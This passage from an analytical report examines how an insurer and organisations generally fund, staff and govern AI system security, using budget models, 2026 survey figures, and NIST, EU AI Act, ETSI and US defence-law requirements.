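A separate budget also has fixed overheads. Somebody has to prepare it, report on it and attend meetings about it, whatever its size. If this takes 60,000 euros' worth of staff time a year, it uses up 6 per cent of a budget of a million euros but 60 per cent of a budget of 100,000. A stand-alone unit with its own director would cost much more, while a separate line in the CISO's accounts would take perhaps a few days' work, so overheads are mainly an argument against small separate units.

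A separate budget could do more harm if its money came out of basic security. THE Journal's *AI Security Spend Surges While Traditional Security Budgets Shrink* covers a 2025 survey of more than 3,100 IT and security professionals for the security company Thales, in which 52 per cent said AI security spending was taking money from existing security budgets. Only 65 per cent of organisations used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, to protect their cloud services. If the insurer postponed multifactor authentication to pay for a prompt injection filter, a thief with a stolen password could still get into the chatbot's customer files.

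Thales sells data protection, and the survey does not show that AI spending caused the gaps in basic security. Moving money to AI security can also be right. If the last 100,000 euros of general security spending prevents 150,000 euros of losses but would prevent 400,000 in AI security, the insurer should move it. Companies also move money without a dedicated budget. In a 2026 benchmark described by Help Net Security, some organisations paid for AI initiatives by reallocating existing resources, and only a smaller group expected AI to increase the total security budget. With a dedicated budget, the finance chief at least has an occasion to ask where the money came from.

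Finally, an activity can get more money just because it has its own budget category, whatever the risk. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, found that companies tend to spread investment evenly over their divisions, so the amount an activity gets depends partly on how the company has divided itself up. Experienced managers showed the same bias when they allocated money in a hypothetical company, where they had no colleagues to please. This suggests that a committee dividing a security budget among networks, accounts, software and AI would give AI close to a quarter. If AI were counted as part of software, it would probably get much less, although the risk would be the same.

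A later survey of finance chiefs, *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang and colleagues, 2025), also found that companies tend to distribute capital relatively evenly. A former chief executive's *Commentary on "The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms"* adds that divisions use information only they have to make their projects look more valuable. An AI security team could do this easily, because few people outside it can check its estimates.

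The label "AI" also covers very different purchases. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that 69 per cent of 500 security executives surveyed by IANS put AI first for new money, while 55 per cent had flat or shrinking budgets. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) described the same 69 per cent as favouring "AI for security", which does not protect AI systems. Vendors add to the confusion by "racing to monetize the AI hype", according to IANS, quoted in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026).

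If AI security gets almost nothing today because it has no budget line of its own, the bias towards even shares could help it. But an even share would match the risk only by luck, so executives should estimate the risk before they name the budget categories.

### Who should pay?

The insurer could pay for AI system security from the CISO's budget or charge each AI project for it. If the CISO pays, protection looks free to the claims department. The department may connect its agent to every claim file to save a week of programming, and leave the CISO to pay for monitoring that access. A charge would give the claims department a reason to ask for less access. It would also bring in the same amount whichever department bought the chatbot.

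Companies face a similar choice when they divide investment money among their divisions. In *Capital Allocation in Multidivision Firms*, Taggart compared fixed allocations from headquarters with a price at which divisions can take as much as they want. Fixed allocations work better when division managers don't see the full consequences of their decisions for the company, and a price works better when the managers have valuable information. Both conditions hold at the insurer. The claims department knows best what its agent needs to do, but a leak would also harm departments that had no part in the project. If the claims department could choose how much testing to buy, it would probably buy too little.

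The charge should depend on what the system can access. If it were 5 per cent of a project's price, the insurer would charge more for an expensive model that only sorts letters than for a cheap agent that can pay claims. Instead, it might charge 5,000 euros a year for a system without customer data and 40,000 for an agent that can make payments. It should collect the money every year because model updates require new tests. A high charge may also tempt employees to use AI without telling anyone. *Companies spending more on cybersecurity but still struggling with AI oversight* (Geller, 2026) reports that unapproved use remains a problem even as IT and security budgets grow.

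The two methods work best together. The CISO's budget can pay for things that all AI systems share, such as the specialists' salaries and agent monitoring. Otherwise the first project would pay for a monitoring system that later projects would use for free. Each project can pay for its own tests, as long as the CISO chooses the testers and decides what they must cover.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

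The insurer still has to decide how much to spend. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model for that decision. It begins with the expected loss if a company adds no security, which is the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds times the damage. If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of happening and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and success would cost 25 million dollars, the expected loss is 10 million dollars. Spending on security makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each dollar helps less than the one before. The company should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

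Gordon and Loeb worked out the best amount for two kinds of formula for S, the probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z:

- a power formula, S = v / (αz + 1)^β
- an exponential formula, S = v^(αz + 1)

Here v is the probability that an attack succeeds without new spending, and α and β measure how well the spending works. With either formula, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss.

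The exponential formula, in which each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, shows where the 37 per cent figure comes from. If the first dollar prevents y dollars of expected loss, the company should spend ln(y)/y of the expected loss. That share is zero when y is 1, because even the first dollar only breaks even. It peaks at 37 per cent when y is about 2.7 and falls to 23 per cent when y is 10, because such effective controls remove most of the loss cheaply.

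Under the exponential formula, a company should also spend nothing on assets that are extremely easy to attack. In an example with 400,000 dollars at stake, Gordon and Loeb find spending worthwhile only if an attack would succeed between roughly 10 and 70 per cent of the time. This may apply to prompt injection. If a persistent attacker nearly always gets past a filter, the insurer may do better to reduce the damage by cutting the agent's permissions. The model leaves out that option because it treats the damage as fixed.

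The model covers a single period and a single threat. It assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average losses, and that no loss would be catastrophic. It also assumes that the company already has some security, so new spending brings no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb say they did not model conflicts between the CISO and senior managers, or a single investment that protects several assets with related risks. The dispute over a separate AI budget is largely about those conflicts, shared controls and fixed costs, so the model alone cannot settle it.

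Gordon and Loeb also left open whether the 37 per cent ceiling applied to every formula that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not by constructing a formula that meets them all and makes it worthwhile to spend up to 50 per cent of the expected loss. When he relaxed a condition about smoothness, the figure could come close to 100 per cent. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool based on the model, cites a later proof that the ceiling holds for "log-convex" formulas, in which each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk as the one before, or a smaller one. The ceiling can fail when the last dollars remove a growing proportion, as when a company pays to close the final route an attacker could use.

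Attackers also respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original Gordon-Loeb model to account for attacks that can come in bursts.

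*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the ceiling to budgets for controlling AI agents, and concludes that a company spending more than about a third of the expected harm is "over-insuring". The counterexamples show that this conclusion is too firm, and 37 per cent is better used as a prompt to check any larger request. More usefully, the paper points out that a company that cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot estimate the harm they might cause, so it does not know whether it is spending too much or too little. The insurer should therefore pay for logs of its agents' actions before it debates what percentage to spend.

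### An invented example

Suppose a company has 4 million dollars for new security measures. Its expected loss is 40 million from general IT and 10 million from AI. Spending z million on a risk with expected loss L reduces the loss to L/(1 + z), so the first million halves it. This is Gordon and Loeb's power formula with α and β both equal to 1, for which the best amount to spend is never more than 25 per cent of the expected loss. The table shows the remaining loss in millions of dollars, with general IT first in each sum. The last column shows the remaining loss if the company has underestimated the AI risk and its expected loss is really 40 million.

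| Given to AI | Remaining loss if the AI risk is 10 | Remaining loss if the AI risk is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 + 40 = 48 |
| 1 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| 2 | 13.3 + 3.3 = 16.7 | 13.3 + 13.3 = 26.7 |

If the AI risk is 10, the company should give AI exactly 1 million dollars. At that point, another dollar would prevent 2.50 dollars of loss in either area, so the company gains nothing by moving money between them. Because an extra dollar would prevent more than a dollar of loss, the company is also spending too little overall. If the AI risk is really 40, AI should get 2 million dollars.

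The company probably doesn't know which figure is right, but giving AI too little could add more to the loss than giving it too much. Giving AI 2 million when the risk is 10 adds 1.7 million to the loss. When the risk is 40, giving it 1 million adds 3.3 million, and giving it nothing adds 21.3 million. If the chance that the risk is 40 is more than one in three, 2 million is a better choice than 1 million. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to give AI more than the lowest estimate would justify, not to give it nothing.

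The best split also depends on how much of the AI risk shared controls cover. If the company spends all 4 million on measures that protect general IT and AI equally, the loss falls from 50 million to 10 million, which is better than any split. Multifactor authentication comes close to protecting both equally against stolen passwords, but it does nothing about prompt injection. If shared controls work on only half of the AI risk, the company should spend 3.5 million on them and 0.5 million on AI alone, which leaves a loss of 13.3 million. Once shared controls cover more than about 81 per cent of the AI risk, it should spend nothing on AI alone.

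Now suppose that shared controls don't help AI at all, and that a separate budget costs 0.5 million in overheads. The best split of the remaining 3.5 million leaves a loss of about 16.4 million. That is worse than the 15 million loss a CISO could achieve by giving AI 1 million from the general budget, but better than the 18 million loss if the CISO gave AI nothing. In this example, a separate budget is worth having only if AI would otherwise be underfunded and the overheads stay below 1 million.

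The answer therefore depends on how much of the AI risk shared controls cover, how uncertain that risk is and how much separation costs. The insurer has one chatbot that uses an outside developer's model, so access limits and logging will cover much of its risk, and a separate unit would be expensive for its size. The insurer could instead reserve a modest sum for AI security within the CISO's budget. A company with hundreds of agents has more risk that ordinary controls miss, and it can spread a separate unit's overheads over far more work.

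### What belongs in a dedicated budget

The insurer can sort most costs by asking whether it would still pay them if it had no AI systems. Those it would still pay belong in the general security budget. EXIN names three new things: text that can manipulate a model, suppliers such as model developers, and assets such as weights and training data. The table applies the test to these three and to the people who do the work.

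| Cost | General security budget | Dedicated AI budget |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and keys | The login system | The extra work of covering agents |
| Monitoring | Network and account logs, the analysts on duty | Records of what agents read and did, and alerts based on them |
| Testing | Websites and networks | Prompt injection tests, repeated after model updates |
| Suppliers | Standard checks | Questions about training data, inspection of downloaded models |
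| Weights and training data | Existing encryption and backups | Filtering of outside data, tests for backdoors |
| People | Existing security staff | AI specialists, or an outside expert on call, and AI training for analysts |

An AI tool that sorts network alerts belongs in the general budget. Tests of whether the chatbot gives correct advice belong in the claims department's budget, unless they check whether an attacker can make it give wrong advice.

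When AI shares a security control with other systems, the AI budget should include only the cost that AI adds. Suppose the login system costs 300,000 euros a year and extending it to agents adds 40,000. The AI budget should show only the 40,000. If it also included a share of the original 300,000, the finance chief might count that money twice or think that the CISO could save it by closing the AI budget.

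The CISO can also count the same benefit twice. Suppose the expected loss from the chatbot is 500,000 euros a year and the login system already cuts this to 200,000. A new filter can then save at most 200,000. If its supporters compare its price with the full 500,000, the login system and the filter together will appear to prevent 800,000 euros of losses from a risk of 500,000. To avoid this, the insurer can enter each risk once in its risk register, list the controls in the order it would buy them, and credit each control only with preventing losses that remain after the earlier ones.

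The insurer should also agree beforehand on who may move money out of the AI budget and what happens to money left over in the autumn. Otherwise, the AI team may buy a tool in December just to avoid losing the money.

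## How do organisations fund and staff AI security now?

Surveys from 2026 suggest that most companies have no separate budget for AI security. They pay for it from the general security budget and give the work to staff who also have other duties. Dedicated budgets are becoming more common, though, and some very large companies have created a full-time post for a head of AI security.

### Dedicated budgets and new money

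The best figures on budgets come from Thales' *2026 Data Threat Report* (2026). 451 Research, part of the data company S&P Global, surveyed 3,120 security and IT management professionals in 20 countries. Thirty per cent said their organisation had a dedicated budget for AI security, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, while 53 per cent said they used existing security budgets. If respondents could choose only one answer, the remaining 17 per cent may charge the cost to AI projects or spend nothing.

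In its introduction, Thales describes the same rise, from 20 to 30 per cent, as a 50 per cent increase in the share of respondents "allocating new security budgets specifically for AI". But a dedicated budget need not contain new money. The insurer could create one by moving 100,000 euros from its general security budget into a separate AI line. The survey therefore shows that more companies are setting money aside, but not that they are spending more in total.

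About four in five respondents worked for companies with annual revenue between 100 million and 1 billion dollars, and 7 per cent worked for companies with 2 billion or more. So the 30 per cent figure is a better guide to medium-sized companies than to the largest banks or a firm with 50 employees.

Other surveys suggest that new money is scarce. In the IANS budget survey, AI was the top priority for new money, but most budgets had not grown. Muncaster reports that median budget growth was flat, while Jones reports that overall security spending rose by 5 per cent. Both can be true, because large increases at a minority of companies raise the total without moving the median. IANS linked growth mainly to a company's ownership and financial results. Security budgets rose at 71 per cent of companies backed by venture capital and 52 per cent of publicly listed ones. A larger budget at one of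 the insurer's competitors may therefore reflect that company's profits more than its AI risk.

RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* covers more than 200 CISOs at retailers, hotels and restaurants, where security spending rose from 0.57 to 0.75 per cent of revenue. But many of them said AI initiatives had no meaningful effect on total security spending, according to Help Net Security, so most of the growth probably had other causes.

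BCG's results are more optimistic. In its *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), over 80 per cent of roughly 300 security leaders were continuing to increase budgets into 2027, and about half expected AI adoption to push up security spending for one or two years before growth returned to normal. BCG surveyed companies around the world and asked about plans as well as past spending, whereas the IANS respondents were all American. Growing budgets can still be too small. The advisory firm ISG found an average rise of 5 per cent for 2026, but 58 per cent of respondents to its *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) said their security budgets could not cover AI-related risks.

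### Why one executive found no new money at all

Chris Schueler of Cyderes found no CISO with extra money to secure AI, a bleaker picture than any of these surveys gives (Alspach, 2026, *Cyderes CEO*). Cyderes runs security operations for other companies, so it would gain if they spent more. Schueler proposes reserving part of every major AI investment for security, which resembles the charge on AI projects that the insurer might use.

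Schueler did not say how many CISOs he asked, and they were not a random sample. He met them through his work, and a CISO has an obvious reason to tell a supplier that there is no extra money. In a random sample, even a modest number of unanimous answers would be surprising if many CISOs had received extra money. If 30 per cent had, the chance that ten chosen at random would all say "none" would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

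Schueler and Thales also measured different things. Schueler asked about additional money, while Thales counted dedicated budgets, which companies can create by moving existing money. Three in ten companies could have a separate AI security budget even though very few of them received new money for it. Schueler's account is a reason not to read the Thales figure as growth, but it is too informal to estimate how many companies have spent more.

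### Heads of AI security

The main evidence on staffing is a study that IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search published in October 2026. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the study covers more than 1,400 CISOs and security staff, but that only 514 CISOs answered the questions about AI. The table gives their answers by company size. The chief information officer (CIO) is the executive who runs the IT department.

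| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Dedicated head of AI security | CISO accountable for AI governance | CIO accountable for AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 9% | 11% | 38% |
| Over $10 billion | 73 | 18% | 7% | 18% |

Many more companies have a head of AI security who also does another job. Among the largest, 47 per cent combine the role with another leadership post, so 65 per cent have someone in charge of AI security. At companies with revenue under 1 billion dollars, 38 per cent combine it, for a total of 44 per cent. Coker gives the 9 and 6 per cent as the share of smaller companies with any head of AI security, but Hinton and Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs lag on AI governance as board oversight trails*, both describe them as dedicated posts only. Coker's article therefore understates how many smaller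 companies have put someone in charge of AI security.

The figure of 18 per cent for the largest companies is imprecise because it represents only 13 of 73 companies. Even if IANS had chosen the 73 at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 11 to 28 per cent. The difference between 9 and 6 per cent in the smaller groups could easily be due to chance.

Team size explains much of the pattern. Lagonsin reports that the largest companies often employ more than 100 security staff, while those with revenue under 1 billion dollars employ fewer than ten. A full-time head of AI security would be more than a tenth of such a small team. Nick Kakolowski, who directs research at IANS, told Lagonsin that AI brings new responsibilities, "but that doesn't mean every company needs to build a new function from scratch". Artico, IANS's partner in the study, would earn fees from filling new posts,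 but IANS did not recommend creating them everywhere.

Most of these arrangements appear to be absorbed or embedded. A security manager who takes on AI as an extra duty is still part of the existing staff, and according to Lagonsin, the large companies are formalising the work inside their security teams. The study does not show how many dedicated heads have their own budget, which a stand-alone unit would need.

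Microsoft, which sells both AI and security products, reports a much higher figure. In an undated guide, it says that 45 per cent of the companies it surveyed had a dedicated AI security team and another 35 per cent planned one. But the guide recommends "cross-functional" teams, and if respondents had those in mind, they might have counted a lawyer, an engineer and a security analyst who meet every month. Over six in ten said their team would report to a security decision-maker, which again suggests an embedded arrangement.

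Companies can also pay the existing CISO more. The *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) says that American CISOs who oversaw all seven AI security functions in a pay survey were twice as likely to get a raise of more than 10 per cent. The extra duties may not have caused the raises, since companies may give both to the CISOs they value most. If the duties did cause the raises, part of the cost of AI security is in the CISO's salary, which a survey of AI budgets would miss.

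Dedicated budgets for AI security seem to be more common than dedicated heads. In the Thales survey, which mostly covers companies with revenue under 1 billion dollars, 30 per cent had a dedicated budget. In the IANS study, 6 per cent of companies under that size had a dedicated head. The samples differ, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many medium-sized companies set money aside for AI security without hiring anyone to lead it.

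### Who is accountable

AI governance is broader than AI system security because it includes deciding which uses of AI a company permits and checking that they are lawful and fair. A chief AI officer or head of AI is accountable for it at 22 per cent of the largest companies, the most common arrangement. Only 7 per cent of CISOs at these companies are accountable for AI governance, but the others may still control AI security. At the insurer, a chief AI officer could decide whether a chatbot may discuss injuries with customers while the CISO decides how to protect the claims files.

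More worryingly, between 14 and 19 per cent of companies, depending on size, had no single executive accountable for AI governance. Boards have not filled the gap. Lagonsin reports that 21 per cent of the largest companies and 9 per cent of the others had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and more than four in ten companies of every size had no plans for one.

Zeltser and Yu, who created the AI Defense Matrix, surveyed over 300 security professionals about who is responsible for decisions on AI security. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarises the results. The most common answer was the CISO or central security leadership, but fewer than half of respondents gave it. One in eight said several leaders shared the responsibility, with none in the main role, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet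 settled who was responsible.

CISOs came only fourth in a survey by the AI security company Acuvity. CIOs led AI security at 29 per cent of companies, followed by chief data officers at 17 per cent, infrastructure teams at 15 per cent and CISOs at 14.5 per cent, according to Security Magazine. Zeltser and Yu recruited security professionals, who may be more likely to work where the CISO is in charge. The wording of the survey questions may matter too, because the CIO can lead the daily work while the CISO answers for the decisions. The only finding common to both surveys is that no single executive role leads AI security at more than half of companies.

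### Does settling accountability lead to better protection?

Organisations with no settled accountability were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to have no dedicated control for any of their AI assets. This does not show that making someone accountable would lead an organisation to adopt controls.

One in eight of just over 300 respondents is only about 40. Suppose, hypothetically, that eight of those 40 (20 per cent) had no dedicated control, compared with 10 per cent where the CISO was accountable. If four of the eight had answered differently, the two rates would have been equal.

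A larger sample would make the link between having an accountable executive and having controls more certain, but it wouldn't explain it. A company may lack both because it started using AI only last month. Controls could also lead to accountability, if buying a monitoring tool forces a company to decide who will answer its alerts. Or some answers may be wrong, since a junior analyst who doesn't know who is accountable may not know about the controls either.

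Zeltser thinks many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about how to secure AI. If so, that explains why they lack both a responsible executive and controls, and appointing an executive who then decided nothing would not help. Settling responsibility first is still sensible, because it costs little and the insurer needs somebody with authority to switch an agent off.

Zeltser and Yu counted a control as dedicated if an organisation had set it up for a particular asset, so a new rule in an old monitoring system could qualify. The company's firewall, passwords and access limits may still protect an asset that has no dedicated control.

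### Tools, reviews and tests

Zeltser and Yu's respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features built into AI and cloud services came next, followed by controls organisations had built themselves. Products designed specifically for AI security came last.

Thales seems to contradict this, because its respondents reported an average of six tools for securing AI applications, and 60 per cent reported five or more. They may have counted general tools that also cover AI, such as a login system that issues keys to agents, or different teams or projects may each have bought a tool for the same job. Only 39 per cent of respondents were highly confident that they understood their data security tools, so the count may be unreliable. Thales recommends managing data security through a single platform and sells data security products, so it has an interest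 in presenting a large number of tools as a problem.

More organisations seem to be checking AI tools before they use them. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64 per cent of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Forty per cent reviewed their tools periodically and 24 per cent only once. About a third had no process.

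An assessment can be a real attack or a form that the supplier fills in, and survey figures suggest that it is often closer to the form. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 113 CISOs had a separate AI policy, but 71 per cent had never carried out adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attacks on their own AI systems, and 37 per cent said it was not currently a priority. Only 19 per cent had defences that detect prompt injection. BCG's figure is similar, at 16 per cent, but only 70 of its 302 respondents answered that question.

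Many organisations also neglect work that security departments have known how to do for years. IANS reports that 21 per cent of the CISOs kept a list of non-human identities, the accounts that programs and agents use, and 14 per cent included those accounts in regular access reviews. A company that does not know which accounts its agents hold cannot limit what those agents may do, even with a prompt injection filter.

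The gap between worry and protection is also widest for agents. Zeltser and Yu found that dedicated controls were least common for the software that connects a model to its tools, the text an agent works from, and agents' credentials. Respondents most often named the text and the credentials as their biggest worries. They worried least about AI-written code, which was the most widespread AI asset. They may trust their existing code checks, but Zeltser points out that employees outside engineering now write such code and often bypass those checks.

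### How reliable are these figures?

Companies with a commercial interest in the results paid for or ran many of these surveys. IT Brief Australia quotes Steve Martano of Artico as saying that "most AI risk data is based on vendor feedback" and describing his firm's work with IANS as the view of the buyers. His point about vendors is fair, but IANS sells advice to CISOs and Artico recruits them, so neither is neutral. Commercial interest can affect which questions companies ask and which results they publicise, even if the figures are accurate. For example, a finding that "58 per cent need more money" helps sell security services more than the opposite finding would.

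Relying on volunteers can also distort the results. In July 2026 the SANS Institute (2026) announced Zeltser and Yu's survey and asked the security community to take part. Those who responded are probably more interested in AI security than the average security manager. Their organisations may have more controls than most, in which case the typical organisation has fewer than the survey results indicate. Alternatively, they may have volunteered because they were worried about having too few.

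Answers also depend on the respondent's job. In a SANS Institute survey, 50 per cent of leaders but only 36 per cent of the staff who do the work said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. Thales found that 78 per cent of chief executives, presidents and managing directors reported no breach of their on-premises systems, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. A survey of CISOs alone, such as the one IANS ran on AI, may therefore describe plans and policies that their staff have never seen.

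Survey questions that mix spending on AI for security work with spending on protecting AI systems are a bigger problem for anyone setting a budget. In a survey by the accountancy firm EY, the share of senior security leaders who spend at least a quarter of their cybersecurity budget on AI was due to rise from 9 to 48 per cent in two years. That money is for AI that helps with security work and may not protect any AI systems. The IANS budget survey also mixes the two, since Jones lists automated security operations among the purposes of the new AI spending. The Exabeam survey, in which AI was the first item respondents would cut, is also mostly about defensive tools. Tarre quotes Exabeam executives on how hard it is to prove that AI improves security operations, so any such cuts may not affect the protection of chatbots. The World Economic Forum reports the two separately, with 77 per cent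 of organisations using AI for cybersecurity.

None of these surveys measured whether companies that separate AI security have fewer incidents, though some measured confidence. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* divides CISOs into optimists, who felt able to manage AI risk over the next two years, and pessimists. The CISO controlled the AI security budget at 81 per cent of the optimists' organisations and 50 per cent of the pessimists'. The optimists were also far more likely to have a full team (41 per cent against 9 per cent) and senior leaders who understood AI risk. Any of these differences could explain the optimists' confidence, and a confident CISO can still be wrong. A CISO can also control AI security spending without having a separate budget for it.

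BCG asked about harm, but it compared companies by their number of AI controls, not by how they organised the work. Across three types of threat, 18 to 29 per cent of respondents with seven or more controls reported a significant impact, compared with 30 to 46 per cent of those with three or fewer. The groups had 18 and 26 respondents respectively, so one person in the smaller group counts for more than five percentage points. Thales asked the same respondents about budgets and breaches, so it could compare breach rates at companies with and without a dedicated budget. Even that comparison might mislead, because a company that has just had a breach has a strong reason to create a dedicated budget.

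## Do laws and standards call for a separate programme?

A law can require special measures for AI systems without requiring a special team to carry them out. The EU's general data protection law does this for personal data. It requires companies to protect the data in proportion to the risk, for example by encrypting it, but lets them decide which department does so. The law also regulates how some companies organise themselves, by requiring them to appoint a data protection officer, give that officer the resources the job needs and let the officer report directly to top management.

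The insurer's CISO can check any AI security rule the same way, looking first for measures that general security rules lack and then for provisions on particular staff or reserved money. The main American and European texts contain many AI-specific measures but very few provisions on staff or money. Banks and hospitals also have their own rules.

### NIST's additions to its general guidance

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped under the six functions that also form the columns of the AI Defense Matrix. The draft Cyber AI Profile keeps these outcomes and adds AI considerations and priorities for each of its three areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart. Megas and colleagues write that the Profile is "not meant to replace existing frameworks".

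The Framework's outcome DE.CM-09 is that an organisation monitors its hardware, software and data for signs of trouble. The insurer's security staff already do this for ordinary servers by collecting logs and setting alerts. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* says the draft's examples for the Secure area include AI in customer service, so the insurer's customer-service agent falls under Secure. The staff could also record what the agent read, which files it opened and what it sent. Under Defend, they could consider whether an AI tool would help them search these records. Under Thwart, they could check whether they would react in time if attackers used AI to work faster. All three additions serve the same outcome, and whoever runs the monitoring could take them on.

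Another outcome, GV.RR-03, calls for adequate resources in line with an organisation's security strategy, roles and policies. The CISO could cite it when asking for money to test the chatbot, but the insurer would meet it equally well from a general or a dedicated budget.

NIST asked reviewers whether it should keep the three areas side by side or present each separately. A separate Secure list would be easier to give to a stand-alone unit, while the current layout suits a CISO who handles all three.

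NIST had not published a later version of the draft Profile by November 2026. When it announced the draft, NIST planned to release a fuller one for public comment in 2026, and more than 6,500 people had joined the group that contributes to it. NIST held three online working sessions on the Profile in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), published in final form in August, covers an earlier workshop and does not replace the draft.

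NIST is taking the same approach to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use and many companies follow by choice. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use by selecting controls and explaining how to apply them. For example, the catalogue already includes least privilege (control AC-6), and an overlay for agents could add that a model's permissions should drop whenever it reads an outsider's text, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends.

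NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* describes five planned overlays, covering generative AI (such as chatbots), predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST intends them to work alongside an organisation's existing risk management programme and controls, and organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The SP 800-53 catalogue already has controls for appointing a senior officer to lead the whole security programme and for including security in budget requests. An AI overlay would add to that officer's duties but would not necessarily require a second officer.

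These plans have also slipped. NIST aimed to publish the first overlay for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, and it will put the outline's content into two later reports (NIST, 2026). By late October its project page listed nothing newer. The insurer therefore has no overlay for its chatbot and would have to adapt the catalogue itself.

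### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider, usually the developer, must make such a system accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

The Article then lists attacks that ordinary security laws rarely mention. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs designed to cause model errors, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not on the list, but it probably falls under the broader duty to resist attacks by outsiders.

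Article 15 doesn't specify who does this work. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, but it doesn't require a separate security team, and providers can scale the system to their size. Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. These people check how the system works in practice, and a company could give the job to experienced claims handlers who know nothing about data poisoning.

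EU law also lets some companies combine the work with general product security. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital parts. A manufacturer counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if its high-risk AI system meets those requirements and it documents that the system has the level of protection Article 15 demands. It can prepare one set of evidence for both laws, as long as that evidence covers attacks on the model.

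Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed it, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as lifts.

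The insurer's claims chatbot is probably not high-risk, because the Act's entry for insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. If the insurer started selling life insurance and trained its own model to set prices, it would have to comply with the high-risk requirements from December 2027. It would then need somebody who can look for poisoned training data, but this could be a member of the CISO's staff, a data scientist or an outside firm.

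### The European standard and the UK code behind it

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is more detailed than Article 15 and has no high-risk threshold, so it covers the insurer's chatbot. It is based on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that spring and later into a full European standard, which national standards bodies approved. The code and the standard share 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal.

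The principles are specific. Under the last one, if the insurer retires its letter-sorting model, it has to dispose of the model as carefully as the claims letters it was trained on, because the weights may contain traces of those letters. An ordinary rule on deleting customer files might not cover the weights.

The first principle matters most for staffing because it requires organisations to include AI security in their cybersecurity training programme and adapt it to each person's role. The insurer would thus extend a course it already runs, which fits an absorbed or embedded arrangement better than a stand-alone one. Eight governments likewise treated the work as part of a wider security programme in their March 2026 supply-chain guidance. Both the code and the standard also have a principle on human responsibility, but it covers designing systems so that people can oversee them and does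 not require a head of AI security.

EN 304 223 is voluntary, but a contract can make it binding. If the insurer writes the standard into its agreement with the chatbot's developer, the developer has to follow it but can still organise its staff as it likes.

### What US defence law requires

The US Congress has gone further and told the Pentagon to build AI security rules on its existing ones. The instruction is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual act that sets policy for the armed forces. It became law on 18 December 2025.

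Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to have a department-wide policy on the security of the AI systems it uses. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025), the policy must address attacks including prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in model files. It must also cover testing, monitoring and staff training. The list of attacks is more up to date than the one in Article 15, and most of it goes beyond what a general security policy would contain.

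Section 1513 concerns AI that the Pentagon buys. It requires a security framework for these systems, followed by purchasing rules that make contractors apply it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover:

- risks from staff, including insiders, and training in AI security
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning
- tampering with AI systems
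- theft or accidental exposure of systems and data
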